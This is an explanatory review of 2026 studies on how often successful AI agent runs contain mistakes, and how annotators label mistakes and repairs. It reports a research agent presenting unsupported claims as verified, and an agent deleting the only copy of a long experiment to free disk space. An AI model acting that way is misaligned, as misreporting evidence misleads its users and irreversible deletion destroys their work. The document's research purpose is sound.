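# Repaired mistakes inside successful AI agent runs: how common they are and what they imply

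## What a repaired mistake is and why it matters

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, clicking through websites, editing files or searching for documents, and reading the result before choosing what to do next. They often make mistakes along the way. A repaired mistake is one whose effect the agent later removes or works around in the same attempt. Such mistakes occur regularly in successful attempts. Researchers who reviewed these attempts step by step found at least one mistake in about 30% to 71% of them, depending largely on what they counted as a mistake.

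### How an agent works

An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language and works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action, software carries out the action, and the model uses the result to make its next choice. One turn of this loop is a step. The full record of one attempt is a run, which much of the literature calls a trajectory or a trace. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps on software bug-fixing tasks and 33 on command-line tasks, with some runs reaching 200.

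Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, a study of agents on web and desktop tasks, write the loop down formally. Let g stand for the goal, and let r, a and o stand for the reasoning, the action and the observation (the returned result) at each step. After step t the agent has the history

τ(t) = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

where o₀ is the initial observation. It then draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the goal and on that history:

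aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τ(t)).

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, which is its tendency to choose one action over another in a given situation. The history contains the agent's mistakes and what the environment returned after them. A wrong belief from step 3 can therefore affect the agent's action at step 30, but the agent can also act on an error message from step 4.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It passes results to the model, executes the actions the model chooses, and sets limits, such as a maximum number of steps. Mini-SWE-agent is a lightweight interface, OpenHands is a larger platform with many tools, and Terminus 2 gives the model a live terminal session to type into. The choice of scaffold affects results. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in these three scaffolds on the same 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of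 its runs in mini-SWE-agent and 45% in OpenHands.

When the run ends, an outcome check decides whether the task counts as solved. Zhao and colleagues took their tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which each task comes with a written instruction, an isolated computing environment and a set of automatic tests. A run passes if the final state of the environment satisfies the tests, whatever the agent did along the way. For a research question, the check may compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues use "failure" only for a run that does not pass. A single wrong step is called an error, or a mistake.

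### A flight search that goes wrong and recovers

Duan and colleagues give an example from a flight query on Delta's website. The agent has to enter the departure airport, but at step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. At step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into it. The agent recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's page and resumes the query.

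The mistake begins at step 3, when the agent makes the wrong selection. The typing at step 4 continues the same mistake, so it would be odd to count it as a new one. The agent recognizes the mistake at step 5 but doesn't repair it until step 8, when it is back on a page where it can continue. To complete the task, it still has to fill in the form and find the flight, and it could go wrong again at either point.

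In this run the agent visibly recognises its mistake before repairing it, but a repair does not require that. Duan and colleagues describe an agent shopping for a product. It has already established that one item exceeds the budget and another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages and learns nothing new. Eventually it ends the loop by picking the qualifying item, without ever describing the loop as a problem in its reasoning. Of the 725 repairs in their dataset, ReInBench, 172 had no observable moment of recognition. Searching an agent's output for phrases like "I made an error" will miss these repairs.

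### Mistake, repair and success

The flight search contains a mistake and a repair, which have to be judged separately from each other and from the run's outcome because each rests on different evidence. A reviewer identifies a mistake by judging the agent's decision at that step, and a repair by finding a later point in the run where the wrong state is gone or no longer blocks the task. Success depends only on the outcome check, which normally examines neither the mistake nor the repair.

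The literature does not always distinguish repairing a mistake from completing the task. Duan and colleagues use "self-recovery" to mean resolving the local error, whatever happens to the task afterwards. Rahman and colleagues say that a run recovers when it contains a mistake but still solves the task. If an agent makes a harmless mistake, never returns to it, and passes, the run has recovered by Rahman and colleagues' definition, although Duan and colleagues would consider the mistake unrepaired. If the agent fixes its mistake and then fails for some other reason, only Duan and colleagues' definition counts a recovery. Neither usage is wrong, but recovery rates measured under the two definitions are not interchangeable.

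Once mistake, repair and success are separate, runs fall into several combinations, and researchers have documented all of them.

Only 29% of the 610 successful command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues examined contained no observable mistake, although people tend to picture a run without mistakes when they hear that an agent solved a task.

Software work shows most clearly how an agent can repair a mistake and still succeed. The agent makes a faulty change, a test fails or the program prints an error trace, the agent changes the code again, and the test passes. Rahman and colleagues attribute much of coding agents' resilience to this kind of feedback, which exposes the mistake and then confirms the fix, even when the agent's own reasoning missed the problem.

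**Success with an unrepaired mistake.** An agent can also pass without repairing its mistake. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to identify an essay about a nineteenth-century war from clues about its author. One clue was that the author had given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent delegated the search to a second agent, which reported a historian with seven matching talks. Wang and colleagues found no searches in the record behind this claim, and several of the talk titles were not clearly about the siege. The main agent adopted the claim anyway, wrote as though it had also confirmed the remaining clues, and repeated all this in its final report. It gave the correct essay title, so a check on the final answer would pass this run, but a reader who relied on the report's account of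 its evidence would be misled.

A mistake that the outcome check misses can do far more damage. Rahman and colleagues report a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The run still counted as solved, even though no later step could have repaired the mistake.

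**Failure despite a repair.** Duan and colleagues grouped 727 runs that contained at least one mistake by how many of the mistakes the agent had repaired. Where it had repaired all of them, it completed the task 60.0% of the time and failed in the other 40.0%. A repair puts the agent back on a workable path, but the agent may still stop too early or deliver something that fails the check. Where the agent had repaired only some of its mistakes, the completion rate was 18.0%, slightly below the 20.6% for runs in which it had repaired none.

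Those last two figures don't show that partial repair is worthless. A run needs at least two mistakes to count as partly repaired, but only one to fall into either of the other groups, so the partly repaired runs may well come from harder tasks. The comparison is also between different runs, so it doesn't measure how a given repair affected its own run. The 20.6% figure does show that about one in five runs passed with every labelled mistake still in place, so success after a mistake is poor evidence that the agent repaired anything.

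In one failed run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent made an early mistake and did not repair it. Its task was to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to find and enter the repository failed and printed nothing. The agent assumed the command had succeeded and wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. An error message indicating that the directory was not a repository appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to stage the finished files. Zhao and colleagues judge that the run was past saving by step 6. An error signal, meaning visible evidence that something has gone wrong, would have been useful at step 2, before the agent built the site on a false assumption.

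Some runs also fail without any single mistake to blame. Rahman and colleagues counted 588 of these among their 2,518 runs, and they describe the failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions. A failed run therefore doesn't always contain an unrepaired mistake that a careful reader could find.

### Why the distinction matters

Zhao and colleagues dispute the common assumption that successful runs go right from beginning to end. If that were so, every mistake would make the run fail, and an agent's chance of finishing a task would equal its chance of getting every step right. That chance shrinks with each added step, so long tasks would look nearly hopeless even for a careful agent. An agent that can repair its mistakes has better odds, and counting its mistakes alone makes it look less reliable than it is. A pass/fail score, which Rahman and colleagues call a single bit, can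 be the same for a flawless run, a run in which the agent typed into the wrong field and corrected itself, and the run that destroyed the experiment. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended has good reason to care about the difference. The difference also matters for supervision during a run. Duan and colleagues point out that a monitor that steps in at every detected error may interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself.

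How often successful runs contain a mistake depends heavily on how a mistake is defined. The 71% comes from Zhao and colleagues, who counted any problematic step. Rahman and colleagues counted a step only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. They flagged such a mistake in 343 of their roughly 1,150 solved runs, or about 30%. The tasks also differ, since Rahman and colleagues included software bug-fixing and biology problems alongside command-line work. But both teams drew many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, and their models and scaffolds overlap, so better agents seem unlikely to account for most of the gap.

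Wang and colleagues report errors in 36.9% of successful research runs, but this isn't comparable with the other two figures. Their labelling rule leaves out mistakes from which the agent recovered and marks only those that affected the path to the answer, such as the unsupported claim about the seven talks. A run in which the agent made a wrong turn, noticed it and fully corrected it would count towards the 71% but not the 36.9%.

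## How to label a run for mistakes and repairs

To label a run, an annotator (a person or model) reads its record from the beginning, marks each mistake the agent made, and notes whether the agent later repaired it. Before starting, the annotator needs written rules for whether a mistake that lasts five steps counts once or five times, whether a typo counts at all, and what would prove that the agent repaired a mistake. Researchers have set these rules differently.

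The run below is a constructed example. An agent has to fix a calendar program that shows overnight events on the wrong day. According to the bug report, the program stores the wrong date, and the fix must work in every user's time zone.

1. The agent lists the project's files and reads the bug report.
2. It tries to open `calender/events.py`, misspelling a path from the listing, and gets a "no such file" error.
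3. It opens `calendar/events.py`.
4. It searches for code that uses the date functions. The search returns five results, but the agent writes that there are three. It never uses the number.
5. It edits the function that displays dates, although the bug report places the problem in the stored date.
6. It runs the tests, and the overnight test fails.
7. It undoes its edit.
8. It rewrites the function that stores dates. The new code applies the server's time zone to every user.
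9. It runs the tests again and they all pass. None of them involves a user in another time zone.
10. It submits the change.

The run counts as a success. It contains four possible mistakes: the mistyped path at step 2, the miscount at step 4, the edit to the wrong function at step 5 and the time-zone error at step 8. The agent repaired the path and the wrong edit, but left the time-zone case broken.

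### Choose what to count

The simplest unit to label is the step. Rahman and colleagues judge only the agent's thought and action in each step, not the observation that comes back. An error message is an observation, so it doesn't count as a mistake, although it may reveal one. Counting each mistaken step separately inflates the number of mistakes when an agent acts on the same wrong belief several times.

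An example from Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, shows how much joining related conflicts can lower a run's mistake count. Their program for diagnosing failed runs analysed a 49-step conversation in which an agent tried to change a flight booking. At steps 13, 19 and 23, the agent left the same non-refundable $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. The program flagged 15 conflicts in the run, then joined those that involved the same fact or rule. This left nine mistakes, with the three omissions of the fee counted as one.

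Duan and colleagues count error events. An event starts where the error first appears and ends where the agent repairs it, if it does. Failed repairs belong to the same event, but an error that comes back after a confirmed repair starts a new one. In the calendar run, the edit to the wrong function is one event that starts at step 5.

For research agents, Wang and colleagues use a larger unit, the semantic span, which is a stretch of the run devoted to one local goal, such as checking a source. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is searching for, which candidates it is considering or what it is trying to verify. Rewritten queries and retries stay in the same span. Labeling by span makes runs from different scaffolds easier to compare, because the raw logs are full of retries and formatting that vary by scaffold. But it loses detail, because two mistakes in the same span can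 end up under one label.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) handles differences between scaffolds by dividing every run according to the commands the agent executed. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng et al., 2026), which trains agents to recover from their own failures, gives each run one label for each of five kinds of error instead of counting individual mistakes: planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management. These labels are enough to compare recovery between kinds of error, but a run with six faulty edits gets the same implementation label as a run with one.

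The error event is the most useful of these units for studying repairs, because each event has one beginning and one outcome. Recording the step numbers is still worthwhile, since it lets someone else recount by step.

### Set the threshold for a mistake

Zhao and colleagues define an error as a "problematic step event" and leave the detailed criteria to a codebook released with the data, so the definition alone doesn't determine whether a typo counts. Read broadly, it covers all four candidates in the calendar run.

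Fewer of them meet all three of Rahman and colleagues' conditions, which are that the decision changed something, was wrong given the evidence at the time, and led away from a solution. The mistyped path fails the first because opening a file changes nothing. The miscount fails the third because nothing depends on it. The edit to the wrong function meets all three.

The full wording of the third condition is that the step "sends the task away from any path that could still solve it". Taken literally, this describes a step from which no agent could recover. But Rahman and colleagues also state that a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it, so the condition must mean that the agent has left the paths leading to a solution but might return to one. Annotators also need to know whether "solve" means doing what the bug report asked for or passing the tests. The time-zone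 error at step 8 counts as a mistake only under the first meaning, because it does not lead away from passing the tests.

Qi and colleagues count less serious mistakes but require stronger evidence for them. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, their annotators could mark a step only if it violated a task requirement, contradicted an earlier observation or was inconsistent with itself. The annotators also had to write a short reason citing the evidence, and a comment such as "the agent seems off-track" was not enough. The miscount clearly meets this standard because the search results contradict it, even though it does no harm.

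Wang and colleagues count only unrecovered errors that affected the path to the answer. They mark a span if it introduces, relies on or finalises an unsupported judgement. Their labels suit a reader who wants to know whether to trust the final answer, but are a poor basis for studying repairs because they exclude repaired mistakes.

Exploration is the hardest case for most of these rules. An agent looking for a bug has to look in places where there isn't one, so a search that finds nothing may have been sensible. Wang and colleagues distinguish between trying an idea and relying on it. Searching for a candidate's name is exploration, but treating that candidate as the established answer without support is a commitment and can be a mistake. Xie and colleagues also exclude routine exploration, along with typos that have no consequences.

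In successful runs, Li and colleagues label wasted work, which is related to mistakes but different from them. Their annotators look for redundant steps, which contribute nothing to the final solution, and trial-and-error steps, which the agent later reverts. An agent might undo a change without having made a mistake, for example after testing a reasonable idea that didn't work. Neither label would cover the time-zone error, because the faulty code is part of the final solution.

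None of these thresholds is meant to catch every kind of damage. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space never left the path to completing its task, so it is unclear whether the deletion meets Rahman and colleagues' third condition. They ran a separate safety audit for such cases, recording whether each unsafe action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent acknowledged the risk. Anyone judging an agent for real use should also label harm separately.

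### Judge each step on what the agent knew then

A decision can turn out badly without having been a mistake. In the calendar run, editing the display function was a mistake because the bug report had already placed the problem elsewhere. If the report had described only the symptom, the display function might have been a sensible place to start. The agent couldn't have known at step 5 that the idea was wrong, because the test didn't fail until step 6.

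Qi and colleagues apply the same principle by telling annotators to follow the agent's own reasoning, actions and observations, and not to fill in unstated steps from their own knowledge. Their automatic detector receives only the run up to the step under review. Human annotators can work the same way by hiding the later steps.

Hindsight is appropriate for finding what caused a failure. In Li and colleagues' method, the annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the failure, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator repeats the question until the earlier steps contain no error or are unrelated to the problem. Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 486 failed runs, in which annotators look for the earliest evident mistake responsible for the failure. A mistake counts as responsible if the agent would have succeeded by acting correctly at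 that step and afterwards.

These methods can't measure mistakes in successful runs because those runs have no failure to trace back to a mistake. Zhao and colleagues define a "decisive error" as the one that determines a run's eventual failure, and they identify it by looking back over the whole run. By that definition, a successful run can't contain a decisive error, yet they also describe successful agents as recovering from decisive errors. It is therefore unclear how serious an error had to be for them to count it in a successful run.

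Annotators may still need to know the right answer. Someone unfamiliar with calendar software could easily miss the problem at step 8 without seeing a correct solution. Li and colleagues give their annotators the reference solution and access to the agent's environment. A good compromise is to use the solution to find possible mistakes, then keep only those that conflict with information the agent already had. The time-zone error still counts under this rule because the bug report stated the requirement.

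### Demand evidence for a repair

Duan and colleagues write a recovery criterion for each error event, describing what an observer must see to conclude that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. They date the repair to the first step that meets the criterion.

The measured length of a repair depends on the criterion for when it is complete. For the edit to the wrong function, an annotator could require the display function to be back in its original form, which happens at step 7, or the overnight test to pass, which happens at step 9. Both criteria are defensible, but the repair takes two steps under the first and four under the second. Annotators should therefore write down the criterion before they look for the step that meets it.

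The evidence for a repair depends on what the log recorded. Duan and colleagues studied web runs that had no screenshots. They accepted a failed action as repaired if later feedback showed that the intended action had worked. If the repair depended on the contents of a page or field, they required support from later feedback or data about the page element.

Duan and colleagues record recognition separately from repair. An agent shows recognition when it acknowledges the error or clearly acts to correct it, such as by undoing the edit at step 7. Rahman and colleagues also ask whether the agent noticed the error on its own or only after an error message. In the calendar run, the failing test prompted the correction, so the run is weak evidence that the agent would notice a similar mistake without a test.

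Xie and colleagues label an error "Recovered" only if the record shows the error, the correction and later evidence that the correction worked. An attempted fix or the agent's claim to have fixed something isn't enough. Their instructions also forbid inferring recovery from the task's success, an inference that Rahman and colleagues build into their definition of recovery. The stricter standard is better for studying repairs, since an agent can succeed at a task with its mistake still in place.

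However, the labels that Xie and colleagues use also leave out some errors. "Unresolved" applies only to an error that contributed to a failed task, and the instructions forbid it in successful runs. So no label fits the time-zone error, which the agent didn't repair and which didn't make the task fail. That error may not be recorded at all, because it and the wrong edit are both implementation errors, and the one label allowed for that category would go to the repaired edit.

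Qi and colleagues provide the missing distinction by sorting errors into three outcomes. An error is repaired if a later step returns to the same matter and replaces the wrong belief or action. It is persistent if a later step still relies on it. It is "unrepaired yet dormant" if nothing later depends on it, and the annotator has to explain why nothing does. In the calendar run, the miscount is dormant and the time-zone error is persistent, since the agent submits the faulty code at step 10. Qi and colleagues used these labels only on failed runs, but the labels work at least as well on successful ones, where it matters a great deal whether an error was a harmless slip or a fault that the tests missed.

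They also consider separately how much of the run a repair takes. Their diagnostic program flags an error if the agent used more than half of the run before resolving it. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but recording the number of steps spent on a repair is sensible. Annotators should also have an "uncertain" label, as Xie and colleagues do, for cases where the log doesn't show whether a correction worked.

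### How the count changes

The table applies each team's published rule to the calendar run. Some teams wrote their rules for other kinds of task, so the entries are interpretations.

| Rule | Mistyped path | Miscount | Wrong function | Time-zone error | Mistakes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, read broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Qi and colleagues | Repaired | Dormant | Repaired | Persistent | 4 |
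| Duan and colleagues | Repaired | Unclear | Repaired | Unrepaired | 3 or 4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "solve" | 1 or 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No, because the agent recovered | Yes | 1 |
| Xie and colleagues | No | No | Recovered | No suitable label | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Redundant | Possibly redundant | Trial and error | No | Not a count of mistakes |

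The miscount is an unclear case under Duan and colleagues' rule, which defines an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure. A wrong number in the agent's notes could have caused a failure if the agent had used it, but it's hard to say what observable state would show that the agent had repaired it.

The count ranges from one to four, although the agent's behaviour is the same in every row. Under every rule that counts mistakes, the run is still a success with a mistake. The rules would disagree if the agent went straight to the right function and handled time zones correctly, leaving only the mistyped path and the miscount. The run would then contain a mistake under the broad reading of Zhao and colleagues' rule, but not under Rahman and colleagues' rule or Wang and colleagues' rule. If the agent instead edited the wrong function, reverted the edit and then got everything else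 right, the run would contain a mistake under Rahman and colleagues' rule but not under Wang and colleagues'. A reported share of successes with a mistake is hard to interpret without knowing whether each of these two runs would be included in it.

### Label before seeing the outcome where possible

Annotators who know that a run failed have a reason to keep looking for mistakes, while those who know that it passed may find a doubtful step acceptable. A difference in error rates between failed and successful runs could then partly reflect how hard the annotators looked.

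Several of these protocols reveal a run's outcome to the labeler. Xie and colleagues include the official test results in their model judge's instructions. Li and colleagues ask different questions about successful and failed runs, so their annotators know which is which. For their benchmark of failed runs, Qi and colleagues give annotators details of the failing tests or unmet requirements. Revealing the outcome is reasonable for finding the cause of a failure, but less suitable for comparing how often mistakes occur in successful and failed runs.

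It is safer to label a run in three passes. In the first, the annotator goes through the run one step at a time and marks mistakes without seeing what comes next. In the second, the annotator reads the complete run to determine what happened to each mistake, and in the third, considers the outcome. Zhao and colleagues used a similar method to test whether a model could detect failing runs early, showing it only the first part of each run, hiding the outcome and asking whether the run could still succeed. Complete blinding usually isn't possible, since the last test output in a run often reveals the result. Saving the first set of labels before opening the later steps limits how much hindsight can bias them.

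### Use two annotators and report agreement

At least two people should label the same runs independently and report how often they agree, because one annotator's labels can't show how much depends on personal judgement. Raw agreement can be misleading because most steps are usually correct, so two careless annotators who mark almost nothing will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement between two annotators and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

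κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 steps and each marks 10 as mistakes. Both mark the same six steps as mistakes and the same 86 as correct, so they agree on 92% of the steps (pₒ = 0.92). If each had marked 10 steps at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. This describes their agreement better than 92% does, because they agreed on only six of the 14 steps that either had marked as mistakes.

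Fleiss' kappa measures how much three or more annotators agree beyond chance. It averages the agreement between pairs of annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label.

| Study | What the annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a run contains a mistake | Cohen's κ 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Which step is the first mistake | Cohen's κ 0.73 |
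| Zhao and colleagues | Main labels in failed runs | Cohen's κ 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues | The step that set off a failure | Cohen's κ 0.73 |
| Qi and colleagues, pilot study | Which steps in failed runs are errors | Fleiss' κ 0.538 |
| Qi and colleagues, pilot study | Whether an error was repaired, persistent or dormant | Fleiss' κ 0.378 |
| Qi and colleagues, benchmark | The step responsible for failure in customer-service runs | Fleiss' κ 0.91 |
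| Qi and colleagues, benchmark | The step responsible for failure in coding runs | Fleiss' κ 0.67 |

Qi and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.538 as moderate, 0.67 as substantial and 0.91 as almost perfect. These labels are conventions, and kappas for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because chance agreement is high when annotators choose between "correct" and "incorrect" but very low when they pick one step out of 30. In the customer-service runs, for example, raw agreement between pairs of annotators was 91.2%, almost identical to the kappa of 0.91.

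Figures also differ in which labels they cover. Rahman and colleagues' figures cover only the first mistake in each run. For software and command-line tasks, they took the full set of step labels from existing datasets, including Li and colleagues' collection, and checked and standardised them. Li and colleagues had two annotators label only a random 15% of their runs, and their kappa doesn't cover the redundant steps they marked in successful runs.

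The high agreement figures from Zhao and colleagues have a similar limit, because they apply to failed runs. They report a kappa of 0.83 for the causes of failure and weighted kappas of at least 0.94 for the timing of key points in the run. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so if one annotator places an error at step 8, the other lowers the score less by choosing step 7 than by choosing step 20. Zhao and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the successful runs behind their 71%.

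Removing difficult cases can also raise agreement. Qi and colleagues labelled 110 coding runs for their benchmark, kept the 86 in which at least two of three annotators chose the same step, and calculated the kappa of 0.67 on those 86. That kappa describes the finished benchmark fairly but overstates how well people would agree on new coding runs.

The lowest agreement in the table, 0.378, is on what happens to an error after the agent makes it. Any count of repaired mistakes depends on this judgement. The figure comes from one small study of failed runs and may not apply elsewhere, but it is a good reason to report agreement on repairs separately from agreement on mistakes.

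How annotators settle disagreements also affects the count. Rahman and colleagues bring in a third annotator and discard the few runs that remain unresolved, while Zhao and colleagues settle disagreements by discussion. In their pilot study, Qi and colleagues count a step as an error only if all three annotators mark it. This rule excludes doubtful errors but also misses real ones. If each annotator independently noticed 80% of real mistakes, all three would mark only 51% of them, while at least two would mark about 90%.

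Qi and colleagues say they required the same unanimity for the fate of each error. Yet their three totals add up to all 331 errors they classified, so none dropped out because of a disagreement. That is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.378, so the classification of individual errors deserves some caution.

### Check the effect of model-drafted labels

Reading thousands of long runs is expensive, so many teams use a language model to draft the labels and have people check them. The human check is essential, since even the best model Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. But seeing a draft may change how people judge the run.

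Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels and supporting evidence, and two people checked these against the full run. Wang and colleagues asked two models from different families to suggest as many possible errors as they could. Two experts then checked the suggestions and added any errors the models had missed. Duan and colleagues also used two models. Three researchers independently checked every label, and could see the models' labels and explanations but not one another's judgements. When the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the entire run together.

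A draft can bias the result by anchoring reviewers to its answer. It can also draw their attention to the steps it marks, so they can easily miss a mistake that the model missed. Comparing two models helps only where they disagree. If both miss the time-zone error in the calendar run, the comparison won't prompt a second look. Asking for as many suggestions as possible reduces this risk, but it also gives reviewers more false alarms, some of which they may accept.

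Drafts can also inflate agreement between annotators, because kappa rises when two people accept the same wrong suggestion. Zhao and colleagues had both annotators start from the same draft, so it is impossible to tell from their figures whether this happened.

Qi and colleagues looked for anchoring in their benchmark, where annotators saw suggestions from three models. The final human label matched a given model's suggestion in 53.2% to 76.8% of customer-service runs and 31.4% to 55.8% of coding runs, so the annotators didn't copy any one model throughout. But these rates can't rule out anchoring, since a match might mean that the model influenced the annotator or that both were right.

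A direct test would be to give a random sample of runs to annotators who never see a draft. If they find more mistakes than the annotators who worked from drafts, or different kinds, the drafts have affected the count. The sample should include successful runs, because when the agent repairs a mistake or the tests miss it, there is no final failure to prompt a reviewer to look for it.

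## How many successful runs contain a mistake

The published counts differ most between the studies with the most similar agents and tasks. Zhao and colleagues found at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, while Rahman and colleagues found at least one in 23%. The figure of about 30% given earlier for Rahman and colleagues also includes software and science tasks.

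### 71% of successful command-line runs

Zhao and colleagues combined seven models with three scaffolds to make 21 systems. Running each system on all 240 Terminal-Bench tasks would give 5,040 runs, but 1,197 crashed or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure problems. To compare the systems fairly, the team kept only the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 systems, then lost another 75 runs to failed executions. That left 1,794 runs, of which 610 passed and 1,184 failed.

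About 71% of the 610 successful runs (roughly 433) contained at least one mistake that an observer could see. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 75%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs cover only 89 tasks and runs on the same task probably resemble each other.

The filtering may have lowered the figure a little, because a task that crashes one system out of 21 is probably more demanding than average, and a long run offers more chances for a mistake. But the final set still has 593 runs on hard tasks, along with 742 on medium ones and 459 on easy ones.

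A broad definition of error may have raised the 71% figure. In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues attribute 9.4% of decisive errors to the environment, mostly to outside obstacles. If they labelled successful runs the same way, then in some of the 71%, the agent hit an obstacle but made no mistake.

The paper also describes the 71% as runs that recovered from an error. But the other 29% are runs with no observable mistake, so the 71% must include every successful run with a mistake, repaired or not. It is safest to read 71% as the share of successful runs with a mistake, since the share with a repaired mistake could be lower.

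### About 30% across three kinds of task

Rahman and colleagues studied runs from three benchmarks. Most of the runs, 1,851, come from Terminal-Bench. Another 565 come from SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software issues reported on GitHub. The team generated the remaining 102 on BixBench, a set of problems in biological data analysis.

Rahman and colleagues give the share of solved runs with a mistake only by domain, but their other figures are enough to work out the total. They report 343 runs that solved the task despite a flagged mistake, and 588 that failed without any single mistake to blame. Those 588 are about 43% of all failures, so:

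588 / 0.43 ≈ 1,367 failed runs

2,518 − 1,367 = 1,151 solved runs

343 / 1,151 ≈ 29.8%

Another of their figures confirms this. They found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, of which 343 succeeded, so 779 failed. Adding the 588 failures without a flagged mistake gives 1,367 again. The whole corpus then divides as follows.

| | Mistake flagged | No mistake flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | 808 | 1,151 |
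| Failed | 779 | 588 | 1,367 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,396 | 2,518 |

The 29.8% is easy to confuse with the same paper's 30.5%, which is the share of runs with a mistake that went on to solve the task. Both figures count the solved runs that contain a mistake, but the 29.8% divides that count by all solved runs, and the 30.5% divides it by all runs with a mistake. They are nearly equal only because those two totals happen to be close.

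The share of successful runs with a mistake varies widely by domain. Rahman and colleagues flagged a mistake in 44% of solved software runs, 23% of solved command-line runs and 4% of solved science runs. They also report that agents solved the task in 72% of the 259 software runs with a mistake and 19% of the 829 command-line runs with a mistake, which is about 186 and 158 runs. Dividing these counts by the domain shares gives roughly 420 solved software runs and 685 solved command-line runs, which leaves about 45 solved science runs. About two of those contain a mistake, so the total is 346, which matches the reported 343 apart from rounding.

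The science figure is weak evidence because it rests on only about two flawed successes. The science runs were also short, averaging 10 steps, so the agents had fewer chances to make mistakes. The annotators were instructed to check each step independently, but their interface showed the correct answer beside the agent's answer, along with suggestions from a model, so hindsight may have influenced them.

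### Why software successes contain more mistakes

Successful command-line runs are less likely than successful software runs to contain a flagged mistake because command-line agents that made one usually failed. Agents made flagged mistakes about equally often in both kinds of work, in 46% of all software runs and 45% of all command-line runs. But software agents that made a mistake usually passed anyway, so their runs still count as successes.

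A high share of successes with a mistake can therefore be a sign of resilience. If the command-line agents had passed as often after a mistake as the software agents did, about 597 of their 829 flawed runs would have succeeded, alongside roughly 527 successes without a flagged mistake. The share of successes with a mistake would have risen from 23% to 53% without the agents making any more mistakes, and they would have solved many more tasks.

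An agent can get the great majority of its steps right and still make a mistake in nearly half of its runs. Annotators marked 4.3% of the steps in software runs and 10.9% of those in command-line runs as incorrect. These steps cluster, with an average of about 2.8 per flawed software run and 7.5 per flawed command-line run.

The numbers from Rahman and colleagues need some caution because their preprint is unfinished. Its discussion still has bracketed placeholders for results on recovery. The introduction gives the corpus as 2,620 runs instead of 2,518, and the difference equals the number of science runs, 102, so someone may have counted those twice. The team also says it selected its benchmark from the corpus, but the benchmark has 600 software runs and the corpus has only 565.

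Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings and their comparisons between domains "directional" because these rest on smaller samples. The total of about 30% is more reliable, since separate figures in the paper lead to the same result. The shares of 44%, 23% and 4% are better read as a rough ordering.

### Why one benchmark gives both 71% and 23%

The difference between 71% and 23% is far too large to be sampling error, and the agents were largely the same. The command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues used came from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Kimi K2. Zhao and colleagues used all five models, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. Both teams used the mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2 scaffolds, and Zhao and colleagues also used OpenHands. The pass rates were also close, at 34% for Zhao and colleagues and about 37% for the command-line runs of Rahman and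 colleagues.

Some of the same runs may appear in both studies, because both teams drew on the CodeTracer collection, which supplied 71.4% of Zhao and colleagues' data.

The labelling rule is the most likely explanation. If the two sets of successful runs are alike, and every mistake under Rahman and colleagues' stricter rule also counts under Zhao and colleagues' broader one, then about 48% of successful command-line runs contain only lesser mistakes. The mistyped path in the calendar example would be a lesser mistake.

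How each team produced its labels may also matter. Some of the step labels that Rahman and colleagues checked came from CodeTracer, whose annotators had looked for wasted work rather than mistakes in successful runs. It's unclear how well checking those labels would catch a serious mistake that nobody had been looking for. The model-drafted labels behind the 71% figure could have made it too high or too low.

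Comparing which steps each team marked in the runs that appear in both datasets could separate these explanations. If the mistakes that only Zhao and colleagues marked were mostly typos and failed commands, the stricter rule used by Rahman and colleagues would explain the gap. If many were faulty edits, Rahman and colleagues' 23% would be too low even under that rule.

Until then, the 71% figure is the better guide to how often anything at all goes wrong in a successful command-line run, while the 23% figure is closer to how often an agent makes a serious wrong decision and still passes.

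### 36.9% of successful research runs

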